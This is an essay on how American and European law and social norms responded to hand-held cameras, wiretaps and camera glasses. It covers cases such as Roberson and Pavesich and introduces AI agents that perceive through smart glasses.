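# How law and social norms adapted to portable cameras, wiretapping and smart glasses, and what this suggests for AI that sees and hears

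## What portable cameras, wiretaps and smart glasses changed

Americans have had to decide how to regulate new ways of seeing and hearing other people since the 1860s, when people first tapped telegraph lines. They had to do so again with the hand-held camera, and now with glasses that contain a camera. Each of these is a *perception technology*, a device that lets its user see, hear or record people in ways that were not practical before. *Bystanders* are the people whom someone else's device sees, hears or records. Neighbours, hotel managers, judges, legislators and regulators have all made rules to protect bystanders, at very different speeds.

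The speed of legal change can vary widely even for one kind of device. In 1862, California's legislature outlawed telegraph *interception*, meaning listening to or recording a communication as it happens. The Pacific Telegraph Company had only just reached the West Coast, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court surveyed the hidden microphones of its day and concluded that the law "has not kept pace with these advances in scientific knowledge".

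Before these devices existed, bystanders needed few rules to protect them because a practical obstacle already did. Nobody had designed it or had to enforce it.

### The obstacle that each device removed

For most of the nineteenth century, a photographer could hardly take a portrait without the subject's help. Sitters went to a studio, posed and stayed still so that the picture would not blur. Ryan Calo, a privacy scholar at the University of Washington, points out in Smithsonian magazine's *The Invention of the “Snapshot” Changed the Way We Viewed the World* that sitters had to cooperate as well as consent.

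In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that contract law had been enough to protect a careful person as long as a portrait required a deliberate sitting. The customer had a contract with the studio, and a court could read into it a promise not to circulate the picture. An English court did so in 1888, in *Pollard v. Photographic Co.*, when it stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a woman's portrait. During the argument the judge asked what would happen if someone had taken the negative "on the sly", and her own lawyer conceded that there would then be no contract to enforce.

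That same year George Eastman put the first Kodak on sale. It was a small box camera that cost $25 and came loaded with film for 100 pictures. When the film ran out, the owner sent the whole camera to Eastman's factory, where workers developed the pictures, reloaded the camera and sent it back. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography* attributes the camera itself to earlier advances in roll film and small fixed-focus cameras, and credits Eastman with making it usable by people with no training. People who knew no chemistry could now photograph subjects who were not keeping still.

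Cameras affected bystanders more as their price fell. At $25, the first Kodak was a purchase for the well-off. One photography journal estimated that amateurs owned more than 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898. Eastman brought out the $1 Brownie in 1900, and five years later a third of American households had a camera. How long society took to respond therefore depends on whether we count from the first Kodak or from the Brownie.

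The need to be close by once limited eavesdropping, much as the need to pose limited unwanted portraits. An eavesdropper, as the Supreme Court recalled in *Berger*, once listened "by naked ear under the eaves of houses", at a window or behind a wall. This was awkward and undignified, and the people indoors could guard against it by lowering their voices or looking outside. The telegraph and then the telephone let people converse over long distances, but a third person could listen in anywhere along the wire. The New Republic's review of *The Listeners*, Brian Hochman's history of American wiretapping, describes how Civil War soldiers opened up the line and connected it to a receiver with their own copper wire. This took little skill, and the main danger was discovery. In 1864 D.C. Williams became the first American convicted of wiretapping, after he tapped business telegraph lines and sold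 what he learned to stock traders.

In 1895, according to the historian Jepsen (2023), New York police began secretly listening to suspects' telephone calls. The New York Telephone Company cooperated fully, so officers could listen to any call in the city. Sources disagree about the law at the time. Jepsen writes that no law then governed evidence from wiretaps, while the Supreme Court in *Berger* referred to an 1895 New York act that prohibited tapping. Jepsen also reports that a police commissioner later escaped prosecution because an 1895 state law was read as letting police tap lines to investigate crime. Most likely, a statute existed, but whether it applied to the police was open to dispute.

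Two arguments suggest that wiretapping did not take away an old protection. Hochman, quoted in Reason, holds that eavesdropping was part of telephony from the start and that people invented the ideal of customer privacy later. On this view, callers never had the security that wiretappers supposedly took from them. Justice Hugo Black went further in his dissent in *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 eavesdropping case, arguing that wiretapping was just eavesdropping by telephone and that eavesdropping was ancient.

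Hochman makes a good point about the telephone in particular, but people who moved a private talk from the parlour to the telephone still gave up some privacy. Black's comparison leaves out how likely the listener was to be caught and how many people he could hear. A man under the eaves could hear one household and might be caught by its owner, while an officer with the telephone company's help could hear any line in the city without the callers seeing him. In 1916 a New York priest who suspected a tap had to test for it by making up plots over the telephone, and he knew he was right when investigators began asking about them.

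People still had one protection against the hand-held camera. They could usually see it, because the photographer had to hold it up, as someone filming with a phone does. Camera glasses removed that protection, because the lens sits at eye level and points wherever the wearer looks, and a spoken command can start the recording.

Google introduced Google Glass, the first widely discussed smart glasses, in 2012 and stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. Glass had a small display above one eye and looked odd, so bystanders who had heard of it could recognise it. The glasses that Facebook (now Meta) and the eyewear brand Ray-Ban have sold since September 2021 look much like ordinary sunglasses. Bystanders therefore have to rely on a *recording indicator*, which is a light, sound or other signal that a device is recording.

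The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Commission statement concerning Facebook View (glasses)* (2021), published the week the glasses reached Ireland and Italy, notes that a phone or camera is generally visible, which puts people on notice, while the glasses had only a very small light. Neither the Irish regulator nor its Italian counterpart had seen proof that anyone had thoroughly tested the light in the field. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) reports that five years later, European regulators were still warning that people could mistake a white light on a frame for a reflection or sun glare.

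These glasses have spread much further than Glass did. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* (2026). Worldwide shipments of smart glasses were 54% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Google plans to launch its new glasses on 10 December 2026, at prices from $395.

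People lost the veto they had as studio sitters when cameras became portable, the ability to take precautions against being overheard indoors when wiretaps arrived, and the notice a raised camera gave them when cameras were built into glasses. Notice does not stop the picture, but most other remedies depend on it, because a bystander who does not know about a recording cannot turn away, complain to the manager or find a lawyer.

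### Who can start a rule

A *social norm* is an informal rule that people enforce by disapproval, ridicule or exclusion. Anyone can start one without money or permission. Americans in the 1890s were enforcing a norm when they mocked camera enthusiasts as "Kodak fiends". A norm works only on people who care what others think, and only when somebody catches them breaking it.

Owners and managers have a firmer tool in the *venue rule*, which applies only to people inside their premises. They can adopt one in an afternoon and enforce it by making people who break it leave. Some venues in New York and London now ban smart glasses.

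A *tort* is a civil wrong for which someone who has already been harmed can sue for damages. The injured person has to bring the lawsuit and usually bears the trouble of it, and a judge decides whether the law recognises the wrong at all. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, judges can recognise new torts without waiting for a legislature. Warren and Brandeis wrote their article to persuade judges to do so. They reasoned that once a stranger could take a picture unnoticed, there was no contract to enforce, so only tort law could be used against the photographer. They wanted damages in every case and, in a small class of cases, a court order against publication. Within a few years, judges began to face lawsuits over portraits and had to decide how far to follow Warren and Brandeis.

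Warren and Brandeis also favored criminal penalties but saw that judges could not create them. That takes a *statute*, a law that a legislature passes. Legislators start the process, often after a scandal or under pressure from an industry, and police and prosecutors can then enforce the statute without waiting for a victim to sue. California's 1862 act was a statute, passed two years before Williams's conviction.

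A *constitutional ruling* is a court's decision that a law or an official act conflicts with the constitution. The challenge typically comes from someone the government has acted against, and in wiretapping cases that has often been a convicted defendant. Berger was a go-between in a scheme to bribe the chairman of New York's liquor authority. Under a state statute, a judge had allowed investigators to hide a recorder in a lawyer's office for 60 days, and what they heard led them to a second office and to Berger. Both sides agreed that the prosecutor had no case against him without the recordings. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the statute was too broad. It let officers listen for two months without naming the conversations they were after or the particular crime they suspected.

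Rulings of this kind bind the government, not the private detectives and corporations that, according to Hochman, did most of the tapping until the 1920s. In 1928 the Court decided that tapping a telephone was not a search, and it did not reverse that position until 1967.

*Regulator's guidance* is a public authority's explanation of how it reads a law that it already enforces. The authority can issue it without a lawsuit or a vote. Guidance creates no new law, but companies have reason to heed it because the same office may later investigate them. In an early example for camera glasses, the Irish regulator issued a statement in 2021 calling on Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run a campaign informing the public about the product. According to CNIL's *Smart glasses*, the French data protection authority first surveyed the public, and respondents' concerns led it to publish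 an action plan and a first set of good practices. It then made the glasses a priority of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable (2026), which brings together the regulators of seven large economies.

Companies and their customers also shape the outcome without making rules. A manufacturer can add a recording indicator, and customers can choose not to buy a product.

### Why these three, and where AI comes in

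Cameras, wiretaps and camera glasses suit a comparison because each removed a different obstacle and because together they drew every kind of response described above. They also had different users, since snapshots were mostly a private pastime, while wiretapping passed from soldiers and swindlers to detectives and the police. Other comparisons are possible. Smithsonian magazine's account of the snapshot relates the Kodak to camera drones, and Hochman regards smart speakers as essentially wiretaps. Any such choice is biased, however, because historians write about devices that caused an outcry, and devices that people accepted without complaint leave little record. Famous cases therefore probably overstate how often a new way of seeing or hearing leads to new rules.

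The evidence is also mostly American, which affects what it can show. American judges can create torts, the Fourth Amendment limits police searches, and the country has no national data protection authority like those in Europe. Lawsuits and constitutional rulings are therefore prominent in the cases of cameras and wiretaps, while regulators appear mainly in the case of smart glasses, where they are European. Countries also started with different laws. Warren and Brandeis noted in 1890 that French law already recognised a right to privacy, which Boston lacked, so a history of the Kodak in Paris would start from a different rule.

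The newest smart glasses also work as *perceiving AI agents*, AI systems that take in camera, microphone or screen input, interpret it and can act on it. Google's forthcoming glasses, for example, connect to its AI system Gemini. In *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall*, Shahram Izadi (2026), who leads the project at Google, describes a wearer asking about a confusing parking sign and hearing an explanation. *Google’s Android XR smart glasses hope to succeed* (Popular Science, 2026) recounts a Google keynote demonstration in which the wearer walked past a café and gave one spoken command. Gemini then prepared a coffee order on the phone in the wearer's pocket, and the wearer only had to tap to confirm it. Meta is also bringing an AI agent to its glasses, and *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) gives the example of booking a flight while jogging.

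The definition excludes cameras that only store pictures and chatbots that only read typed text. The older devices needed a person to do the interpreting. In 1911, when private detective William Burns hid a listening device under a hotel couch in Cincinnati to catch legislators taking bribes, he had to put a stenographer in the next room to write down what they said. A perceiving AI agent does the stenographer's work itself and can then act on what it has heard.

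## How people and venues responded to the portable camera

Complaints about the hand-held camera reached American newspapers within months of the first Kodak. In 1888 the Hartford Courant declared that "the Kodak has added a new terror to the picnic", as quoted in The Smart Set's *Out of Focus*. The paper worried that a sedate citizen could no longer fool about without somebody passing a photograph of it around his Sunday school. The next year, according to History News Network's *Privacy Was Doomed by Imagining it as Property*, the New York Times described the amateur who, when a young woman refuses to be photographed, tries to catch her off guard "just out of spite". In July 1891 the founder of a New Jersey resort banned Kodaks from its beach without waiting for a court or legislature to act.

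### How many cameras there were

Few Americans owned a Kodak when the complaints began. The Saturday Evening Post's *Vintage Advertising* (2021) puts first-year sales at 2,500, and American Heritage's *Take A Kodak With You* counts 13,000 owners by 1889. Kodak had sold 100,000 cameras by the mid-1890s, half of them in Europe, according to EBSCO's *Kodak Introduces Brownie Cameras*. That leaves about 50,000 in a country of some 70 million, or one for every 1,400 Americans.

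Other makers had been selling small cameras since the early 1880s. American Heritage's *You Press The Button, We Do The Rest* explains that people called these "detective cameras" because the people being photographed sometimes did not recognise them as cameras. But the alarm came from the behaviour of a fairly small number of owners, many of whom took their cameras to the same crowded places.

The figures for later years are harder to reconcile. One photography journal's estimate of 1.5 million roll-film cameras by 1898 covers every make, while Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* gives 1.2 million by 1905 for Eastman's company alone, so the two figures are compatible. The journal's estimate still looks high. If Kodak had sold only 100,000 by about 1896, rival makers must have sold most of the other 1.4 million. A photography journal also had reason to make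 its hobby sound popular.

Kodak's figure of 1.2 million fits the sales figures for the $1 Brownie. Dealers sold the first 5,000 immediately, DPLA's *Photography for Everyone* reports more than 150,000 sales in the first year, and EBSCO gives a total of almost 250,000 by the end of 1901. Four more years at that pace, added to the Kodaks sold in the 1890s, would bring the total to around a million. The Saturday Evening Post's figure of 10 million cameras by 1905 is probably a mistake, since it would have required sales of more than two million a year after 1901.

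Smithsonian magazine also reports that by 1905 Eastman had persuaded nearly a third of the American population to take up photography. That would be about 28 million people, or more than 20 users for every Kodak ever sold. An earlier Smithsonian article, quoted in Photo Editor's *By 1905 a third of American households possessed a camera* (2014), gives the lower figure of a third of households. That would be roughly six million homes, still far more than Kodak's own sales could supply, though other makers' cameras would account for some of the difference. One claim may well be a garbled copy of the other. The safer conclusion is that Americans owned tens of thousands of Kodaks when the first bans appeared and perhaps a million by 1905.

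### The "Kodak fiend"

Critics of the new hobby called intrusive photographers "camera fiends". *Rethinking Propriety in the Age of Instantaneous Photography* (2020), an article in the journal Victorian Literature and Culture, describes the camera fiend as an amateur who intrudes on strangers to photograph them at vulnerable moments. The British newspaper items it cites run from the Hampshire Telegraph's "The Camera Fiend" in September 1889 to a London Daily News piece of February 1911 headed "Have You Met the Camera Fiend?" In 1911 E. W. Hornung also published *The Camera Fiend*, a novel that merged the intrusive amateur with a frightening scientist. Newspapers were still using the insult more than 20 years later, which suggests that it had not stopped the behaviour.

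Americans used the word more loosely, sometimes for people so absorbed in taking pictures that they missed their trains. The Metropolitan Museum of Art describes "camera fiends" who formed clubs and published magazines for one another. Because the label covered both men who prowled beaches with cameras and harmless hobbyists, it did little to punish either.

Etiquette generally discouraged snapshots through embarrassment, its only penalty. If the subject or somebody nearby noticed the camera and objected, the photographer could put it away or look like a fiend in front of the company. Embarrassment mattered more to a guest at a garden party than to a day tripper on a crowded beach, who would never see those people again. An objection could also make things worse, as with the spiteful amateur in the New York Times, who took the refusal as a reason to be sneakier.

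Much of the ridicule also fell on the people in the pictures. In December 1890 the Hawaiian Gazette's *The Kodak Fiend* called the fiend "merciless and omnipresent" and advised readers to stand erect and wear a kindly face, since he might snap them at any moment. Gilbert and Sullivan's operetta *Utopia, Limited*, which opened in London in October 1893, mocks the modesty of twin princesses who sing about posing for the Kodak. In 1894 the Century Magazine printed Benton's *The Kodak Fiend*, a comic poem in the dialect that magazines then gave to Black characters. The speaker warns a friend to stay indoors because the fiend does not care whether people are clean and will photograph them in their rags. All three works treat the camera as unavoidable and leave it to the subjects to adapt.

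As late as 1900, the Ladies' Home Journal wrote that the etiquette of the "kodaker" had "not kept pace with the development of the 'kodak'". The magazine blamed people who, after twelve years of mockery, still could not understand why anyone would mind being photographed by a stranger. *Kodak Camera* (2019), a chapter by legal scholar Jessica Lake, opens with the passage.

Some subjects went further than mockery. According to Smithsonian magazine, a New York Times column reported that Reginald Vanderbilt, a railway heir, horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him without permission. The same column noted President Theodore Roosevelt's impatience with people who tried to "Kodak him". Violence like Vanderbilt's came too late to stop the picture, and although a rich man could shrug off an assault charge, a young woman alone on a beach could hardly respond the same way.

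Newspapers told readers to "beware the Kodak" and called portable cameras "deadly little boxes", but they also published photographs of famous people taken without their knowledge. They paid twice as much for these as for studio portraits, so photographers had little reason to stop taking them.

### How a resort came to ban the Kodak

Modern accounts of the bans often repeat a single passage. Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) copied it from a page by the American broadcaster PBS, and *Camera fiends*, a post on the Kottke blog, also reproduced it. The passage describes a camera fiend prowling beach resorts, a notice at an unnamed resort forbidding Kodaks on its beach, and a ban at the Washington Monument "for a time". It gives no date for either ban. Press reports from the time give more detail about at least one beach.

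In September 1891 the American Journal of Photography's *Hand Camera Snap Shots* reprinted a dispatch of 27 July from Asbury Park, New Jersey. "Founder Bradley" had banned Kodaks on the beach and told the police to arrest on sight anyone taking snapshots. "If they press the button the police will do the rest", the writer joked, playing on Eastman's slogan. Photographers had become a nuisance to bathers and courting couples. Many young women had stopped bathing in the surf because they feared that pictures of their legs would end up in albums. Young men who had seen such pictures were discussing them in public.

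A grievance like this becomes a rule only if someone with power over the place takes it up. James Bradley had that power because he had bought the land. Monmouth Timeline's *James Bradley* reports that he bought 500 acres of scrub in 1870, laid out streets, and later served as mayor and city commissioner, imposing his views of proper behaviour as far as he could. He also owned bathing establishments. The local history *James A. Bradley and Asbury Park* describes his boardwalk signs urging women to be modest in their bathing suits, and the more concealing costume he made them adopt.

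The dispatch also suggests a political motive. Its writer believed that Bradley banned Kodaks to win back bathers who had complained loudly when he made them wear stockings in the water. Enforcing the ban required almost no extra resources, since his police were already on the beach. The piece is comic, however, so its "shrieks of joy" from the ladies are not reliable evidence of what they thought.

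Arrest was much worse for a photographer than embarrassment, and it did not depend on his caring what anyone thought. But the police had to catch him in the act, so he was probably safe once he had taken his picture and closed the camera case. Bradley's orders also applied only within the town, and he had no authority over Long Branch, a gambling resort six miles north that he despised.

Even inside Asbury Park he needed support for his rules. In the same year he wanted to turn off the electric lights at eleven at night, to discourage what young couples did on the sand, but he could not persuade the town. The Kodak ban restricted a few photographers to protect many bathers, while a blackout would have annoyed nearly everybody. Venue rules tend to survive when they protect more customers than they irritate, and camera bans easily met that condition while cameras were rare.

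Private owners could act without such politics. An undated newspaper item, Utah Digital Newspapers' *A Photographer Nerve*, describes how Hamilton Twombly used to open his estate near Morristown, New Jersey, to the public. One morning two strangers drove up as his wife was getting into her carriage. One called her by name, and when she turned, the other took her picture and they drove off. Twombly then ordered his staff to keep out all strangers. The two men still had their photograph, but everyone else who had enjoyed the grounds lost access. He could have banned only cameras, but a gatekeeper can recognise a stranger much more easily than a camera hidden in a coat.

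The ban on Kodaks at the Washington Monument was short. The George Eastman Museum's *Newspaper article regarding S. A. Grant, Acting Secretary of War* catalogues an 1891 clipping about Grant's permission to use Kodaks there. The ban can therefore have lasted three years at most, unless the permission was only partial. The clipping came from Kodak's collection, under the heading "Kodak Courtesies", and the museum lists it as an advertisement, so the company clearly thought the news was good for sales. A monument on public land had no bathing customers to placate, and its visitors were the people who wanted pictures.

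### What the informal rules achieved

Snapshots became ordinary anyway. Most early ones showed weddings, parades, children, pets, seaside holidays and picnics, and went into family albums. Kodak promoted this use heavily. By the end of the century it was spending $750,000 a year on advertising, and one of its slogans was "A vacation without a Kodak is a vacation wasted". The beach bans probably faded mainly because a resort owner who turned away a few enthusiasts by banning cameras in 1891 would have been turning away families after the Brownie. The George Eastman Museum's *Article regarding Kodak photography being forbidden at beach*, a clipping from about 1894, records a second beach ban, but there is no good evidence that either ban outlasted the decade.

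People still cared about privacy, but surviving snapshots suggest that their reaction depended on who held the camera. In about 1898, according to the Newport Historical Society, the sugar magnate Henry Havemeyer photographed two young Vanderbilts, from the same family as the man with the horsewhip, as they posed at Bailey's Beach in Newport. The society's *Through a Candid Lens* shows that he was still taking pictures in August 1922, when he photographed men and women in bathing clothes chatting on the sand. Havemeyer spent his summers among these people, so his pictures are weak evidence of how they would have treated an outsider, but they do show that rich families who resented strangers' cameras accepted a friend's.

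Without any help from the law, people came to accept family snapshots but still thought it rude to photograph strangers. Sarah Igo, a historian of privacy, argues in *The Known Citizen* that the impulse to peer into other people's affairs, long a feature of village life, "had never actually subsided". On that view, the camera was a better tool for an old habit. But villagers could usually find out who was gossiping about them and gossip back, whereas a woman in a stranger's album could not find out who had photographed her or respond in kind.

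Women at the resorts bore most of the burden. They gave up swimming while the photographers went on taking pictures, and the man in authority who finally helped them had earlier told them to cover their legs. Camera sellers made the imbalance worse with advertisements that compared photography to hunting and often showed men taking "shots" of women who did not know they were being photographed. Women bought cameras too, and Eastman's early campaigns featured them as users, so a blanket ban also took a pastime away from some of the people it protected.

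Robert Mensel's article "Kodakers Lying in Wait" (1991), which covers amateur photography and privacy in New York from 1885 to 1915, is the main scholarly account of how the people photographed felt. Mensel writes, as quoted by History News Network, that many felt "a profound sense of exposure and violation" when a stranger photographed them or when they found their pictures on sale. Dry goods stores and vending machines sold photographs of strangers, and cigarette packets included them for free. Bradley's police could stop a man from taking a picture, but they could do nothing once he had taken it home and sold it. Good manners in Rochester could not help Abigail Roberson either, a teenager who found her face on a flour company's advertisements and went to court.

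## How courts and legislatures created a right to one's image

When Abigail Roberson sued in 1900 over the flour advertisements, no state high court in the United States had recognised a *right to one's image*, a legal right to control some uses of one's picture. The idea that she might have such a right came mostly from a law review article published only ten years earlier.

### The argument of 1890

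Warren and Brandeis began *The Right to Privacy* by describing how judges had extended the common law, the law that courts build up case by case. At first it covered only blows, then threats of blows, then a neighbour's smoke and noise, and then slander. They thought it needed extending again because of "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise", meaning snapshots that needed no posing and a press that had turned gossip into a trade.

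Libel law could not give people a right to their image, because a libel had to damage the victim's reputation. A truthful and flattering picture might only distress its subject, and American law gave no compensation for distress alone.

Warren and Brandeis looked for a rule that judges already applied and that covered more than judges had admitted. They found it in cases about private papers. A court would stop a stranger from printing someone's letters even if the letters were dull and worth nothing. They imagined a husband whose diary mentions an evening when he and his wife ate apart. A court would forbid a stranger who got hold of the diary to publish the entry or even the fact it recorded, although a fact is nobody's literary work. In *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English court had stopped a man from printing a descriptive catalogue of etchings that Albert and Queen Victoria had made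 for their own amusement. Warren and Brandeis concluded that ordinary property rights could not explain such rulings, that judges had been protecting "an inviolate personality", and that a face deserved at least as much protection as a letter.

This argument has a weakness. The owners of the letters and etchings had kept them from the public, and outsiders usually gained access through a breach of trust, but most people show their faces to everyone they pass in the street. Warren and Brandeis called the portrait "the simplest case" for extending the law, but this difference made it a harder case than the diary.

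Warren and Brandeis also limited the right. It would not cover matters of public interest, reports of court proceedings, most spoken gossip, or anything the person had already published or agreed to have published. They said no formula could separate private matters from public ones. In their example, a newspaper should not report that a shy private man cannot spell, but it may report this about a man running for Congress. They meant their principle to apply to photographers and to any device that reproduced "scenes or sounds", but their detailed rules cover only publishing, and they proposed nothing definite about the mere taking of a photograph.

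A reviewer for the historians' site H-Soz-Kult points out that scholars long ago refuted the popular story tracing the article to photographers who intruded on the wedding of Warren's daughter.

### Where advertisers got their faces

The pictures that people went to court over came mostly from studios, not from the strangers with concealed cameras who worried Warren and Brandeis. Samantha Barbas explains why in *From Privacy to Publicity* (2013). In the 1890s a new printing process, the halftone, let publishers put photographs on the same page as type, and the makers of soap, cigars and patent medicines wanted faces to advertise their products. They had trouble hiring models because a modelling trade did not yet exist, many people suspected artists' models of prostitution, and respectable people thought it shameful to let their faces be used to sell goods. But photographers kept the negatives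 of everybody who had sat for them, and advertisers bought or stole the ones they needed.

Elizabeth Peck, an Iowa widow who never drank, sat for a portrait in 1904. The photographer sold the negative to the makers of Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey. The Chicago Tribune then printed her face as that of a Chicago nurse, Mrs. A. Schuman, who recommended the whiskey to her patients. In 1909 the U.S. Supreme Court let Peck sue for libel, reasoning that a considerable and respectable part of the community would think less of her.

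Contract law had therefore failed to protect even people who sat for portraits, the case where Warren and Brandeis thought it had been good enough for a careful person. A sitter could sue the photographer for breaking an implied promise, but she had no contract with the whiskey company. Even if she won, she could recover only lost money, and a private person's face usually had no market price.

Legislators had noticed the problem before Roberson sued. California made it a misdemeanour to print anyone's portrait in a newspaper without consent, so *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights* (Gandhi, 2026) is probably wrong to call New York's later act the first such state law. After a patent medicine advertisement used a picture of President Cleveland's wife, a bill in Congress would have banned the display of any woman's likeness without her permission. A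 New York bill of the late 1890s, which failed, would have imposed at least a year in prison for printing the portrait of any living resident, even the governor, in a newspaper, magazine or book without written consent.

### Roberson's defeat

Roberson was a 17-year-old orphan who had gone to a Rochester studio for a portrait for her own use. Months later, Gandhi writes, she saw her face on a bag of flour at a neighbour's house. The Franklin Mills company had circulated about 25,000 prints of her portrait under the words "Flour of the Family", which hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. According to her complaint, people who recognised her jeered, and she suffered a nervous shock that confined her to bed and required a doctor. She asked for $15,000 and an order against further use of her picture.

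Franklin Mills and the Rochester Folding Box Company, which printed the advertisements, filed a demurrer, arguing that Roberson had no case even if everything she alleged was true. Two lower courts ruled for her. On 27 June 1902 the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled against her by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.* (1902).

Chief Judge Alton Parker, writing for the majority, found no trace of a right of privacy before 1890. He concluded that the English cases Warren and Brandeis had relied on all rested on property, contract or trust. He argued that if judges banned a flour poster because it hurt someone's feelings, they would have to ban newspaper portraits, descriptions in words and spoken insults for the same reason, along with the publication of pictures taken in the street by "an impertinent individual with a camera". He also did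 not believe a court could separate public people from private ones, and asked whether a woman who became famous for an act of heroism would lose her privacy because of it.

Parker said that a legislature could draw an arbitrary line without affecting the rest of the law, but a court could not, because its decision in one case governs every later case like it. He described a rule that a legislature might pass, prohibiting the use of another person's name or picture in advertising without consent.

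This argument was stronger than his critics acknowledged. Warren and Brandeis had themselves admitted that their right had no fixed limits, and nobody in 1902 could say how later judges would apply it. The public turned against the opinion because of its remark that other people would have taken the advertisement as a "compliment to their beauty".

Judge John Gray, dissenting in Roberson's favour in 1902, replied that equity, the branch of law that deals in injunctions, exists to remedy wrongs that the older rules do not cover. If a court will protect an unpublished letter, he could not see why it should refuse to protect a person's image. He drew the line that Parker had said no court could draw, at the use of a person's image for gain. But he thought the law could do nothing about snapshots as such. He called taking someone's picture against her will "a species of aggression", but also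 "an irremediable and irrepressible feature of the social evolution".

### New York's narrow statute

The New York Times condemned "savage and horrible practices" and called for a law against them. One magazine suggested a line of "Chief Justice" cigars with Parker's face on the box. A few newspaper readers took his side and asked what harm a good likeness could do.

In 1903 the legislature passed almost exactly the rule that Parker had sketched. *The Case That Started It All* (Spears, 2008) quotes the current version, under which anyone who uses a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent commits a misdemeanour. The person whose name or image was used can sue for an injunction and damages, with extra damages if the use was knowing. In *Kline v. Robert M. McBride & Co.* (1939), a New York Supreme Court judge traced the act to the suggestion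 in Parker's opinion.

New York had followed a pattern that recurs in this history. A plaintiff whom the public pities loses in court, the judges' reasons show where the law stops, and legislators extend it just far enough to cover her case. Complaints alone had not settled whether existing law gave a remedy. Parker's opinion established that it did not, and supplied a draft of the missing rule.

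The 1903 act probably passed where the bill of the 1890s had failed because it was narrower. It threatened advertisers rather than every newspaper in the state. Advertisers hardly had an organised industry yet, as Barbas notes, and few people would defend their practices publicly. The act still made some concessions to business. By 1939 it let photographers hang customers' portraits in their studios as samples until the customer objected in writing, although an English judge had forbidden a photographer to exhibit a customer's portrait half a century earlier.

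The act did not help Roberson, who never received compensation and became a music teacher. It also seems to have limited how far the state's privacy law could develop. Spears found in 2008 that New York's highest court had refused every time it had a chance to recognise a broader privacy right, which had happened several times since *Roberson*.

Defeats like hers did not always produce a statute. A few years earlier, the nephew of Mary Schuyler, a dead philanthropist, had asked New York's highest court to stop an exhibition from showing a statue of her. He lost, and no law followed. In Michigan, the widow of Colonel John Atkinson, a Detroit lawyer, tried to stop a manufacturer from putting his name and portrait on cigar boxes. The judges refused, called the matter "one of the ills that under the law cannot be redressed", and left any remedy to the legislature, as Parker later would. Michigan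 had no such right until its supreme court recognised one in 1948. In Rhode Island, a man who found himself in a newspaper advertisement for coats lost his privacy claim in 1909, and legislators did not act for more than half a century.

The Schuyler and Atkinson suits concerned dead people, whom the advertisement or statue could no longer humiliate. The Rhode Island plaintiff was alive, but a man in a coat advertisement probably drew less sympathy than a teenage girl ill in bed. Public sympathy seems to have mattered more than the gap in the law, which was much the same in all four cases.

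### Georgia and the spread of privacy torts

Most states took a different route to the right, which began with a plaintiff who won. Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, found his photograph in a life insurance advertisement in the Atlanta Constitution. The text below it said that he had bought insurance in his healthy years and was now drawing a dividend. Next to him was a picture of a sickly, badly dressed man who, according to the advertisement, had not bought any. Pavesich had no policy with the company and had never made such a statement. The insurer's agent had got the negative from the photographer.

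In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co.* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia considered the New York opinions and unanimously rejected Parker's and followed Gray's. Justice Cobb admitted that no court had recognised a right of privacy before 1890 but denied that this settled the question. He thought courts may not invent principles but must apply old ones to new facts. He found the principle in natural law, which he thought any sane person recognised by instinct, and in the guarantees of liberty in the state and federal constitutions. He also cited old offences that made sense only as protections of privacy. Roman law punished a man for shouting until a crowd gathered around someone, and English law punished eavesdroppers who lingered under windows and then spread tales.

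Cobb answered Parker's concern about press freedom by treating an advertisement as something other than speech. He reasoned that a person who seeks office opens his life to scrutiny, but gives up privacy only as far as seeking office requires. Forty years after slavery ended in Georgia, he also compared a man whose face is used against his will for another's business to a slave. Allen (2012) examines this comparison in *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* and identifies the decision as the first in which a state high court recognised a freestanding privacy tort.

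In 1904 Virginia passed a statute much like New York's. Courts in Louisiana, Kentucky and Missouri recognised the right between 1906 and 1911. By 1911 at least six of the 46 states had recognised it, two by statute and four by court decision. The last states took much longer. Minnesota's supreme court accepted the right in 1998, in a suit by two women against Wal-Mart after a nude holiday picture they had left at a store for developing was circulated. By that court's count, only North Dakota and Wyoming had still not recognised it.

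In 1960 William Prosser, dean of the law school at Berkeley, went through more than 300 privacy cases and argued that judges had created four separate torts under one name:

- *Intrusion* is prying into someone's private space or affairs, for example with a hidden microphone.
- *Public disclosure* is publishing true but embarrassing facts about someone's private life.
- *False light* is publicity that gives a false impression of someone, as the fake insurance testimonial did.
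- *Appropriation* is using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit, which is what Roberson had complained of.

Courts, including the Georgia Court of Appeals in *Cabaniss v. Hipsley* (1966), adopted Prosser's scheme. It made the law easier to teach and to plead. It also separated taking a picture, which could only be intrusion, from using it later. Prosser thought that photographing someone in a public place was not intrusion, because the photograph recorded only what anyone there was free to see.

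Appropriation claims gradually became less about hurt feelings, as in Roberson's case, and more about money. By 1920 Gladys Loftus, whose picture had appeared on film posters around New York City, was asking a court to make the advertiser pay her, with no mention of humiliation. Prosser concluded that the tort now protected an interest "not so much a mental as a proprietary one". Celebrities gained a separate *right of publicity*, a right to the commercial value of their fame. Barbas attributes the change to attitudes towards advertising, which had been disreputable in 1900. By the 1940s many people would have been flattered to appear in it.

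Private people lost some protection in this change, even in Georgia. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state law, reports that the Georgia Supreme Court suggested in 2013 that a private plaintiff can recover only the value of the use, and nothing for the indignity. That is hard to reconcile with *Pavesich*, where the court let an unknown artist recover without proving a specific loss.

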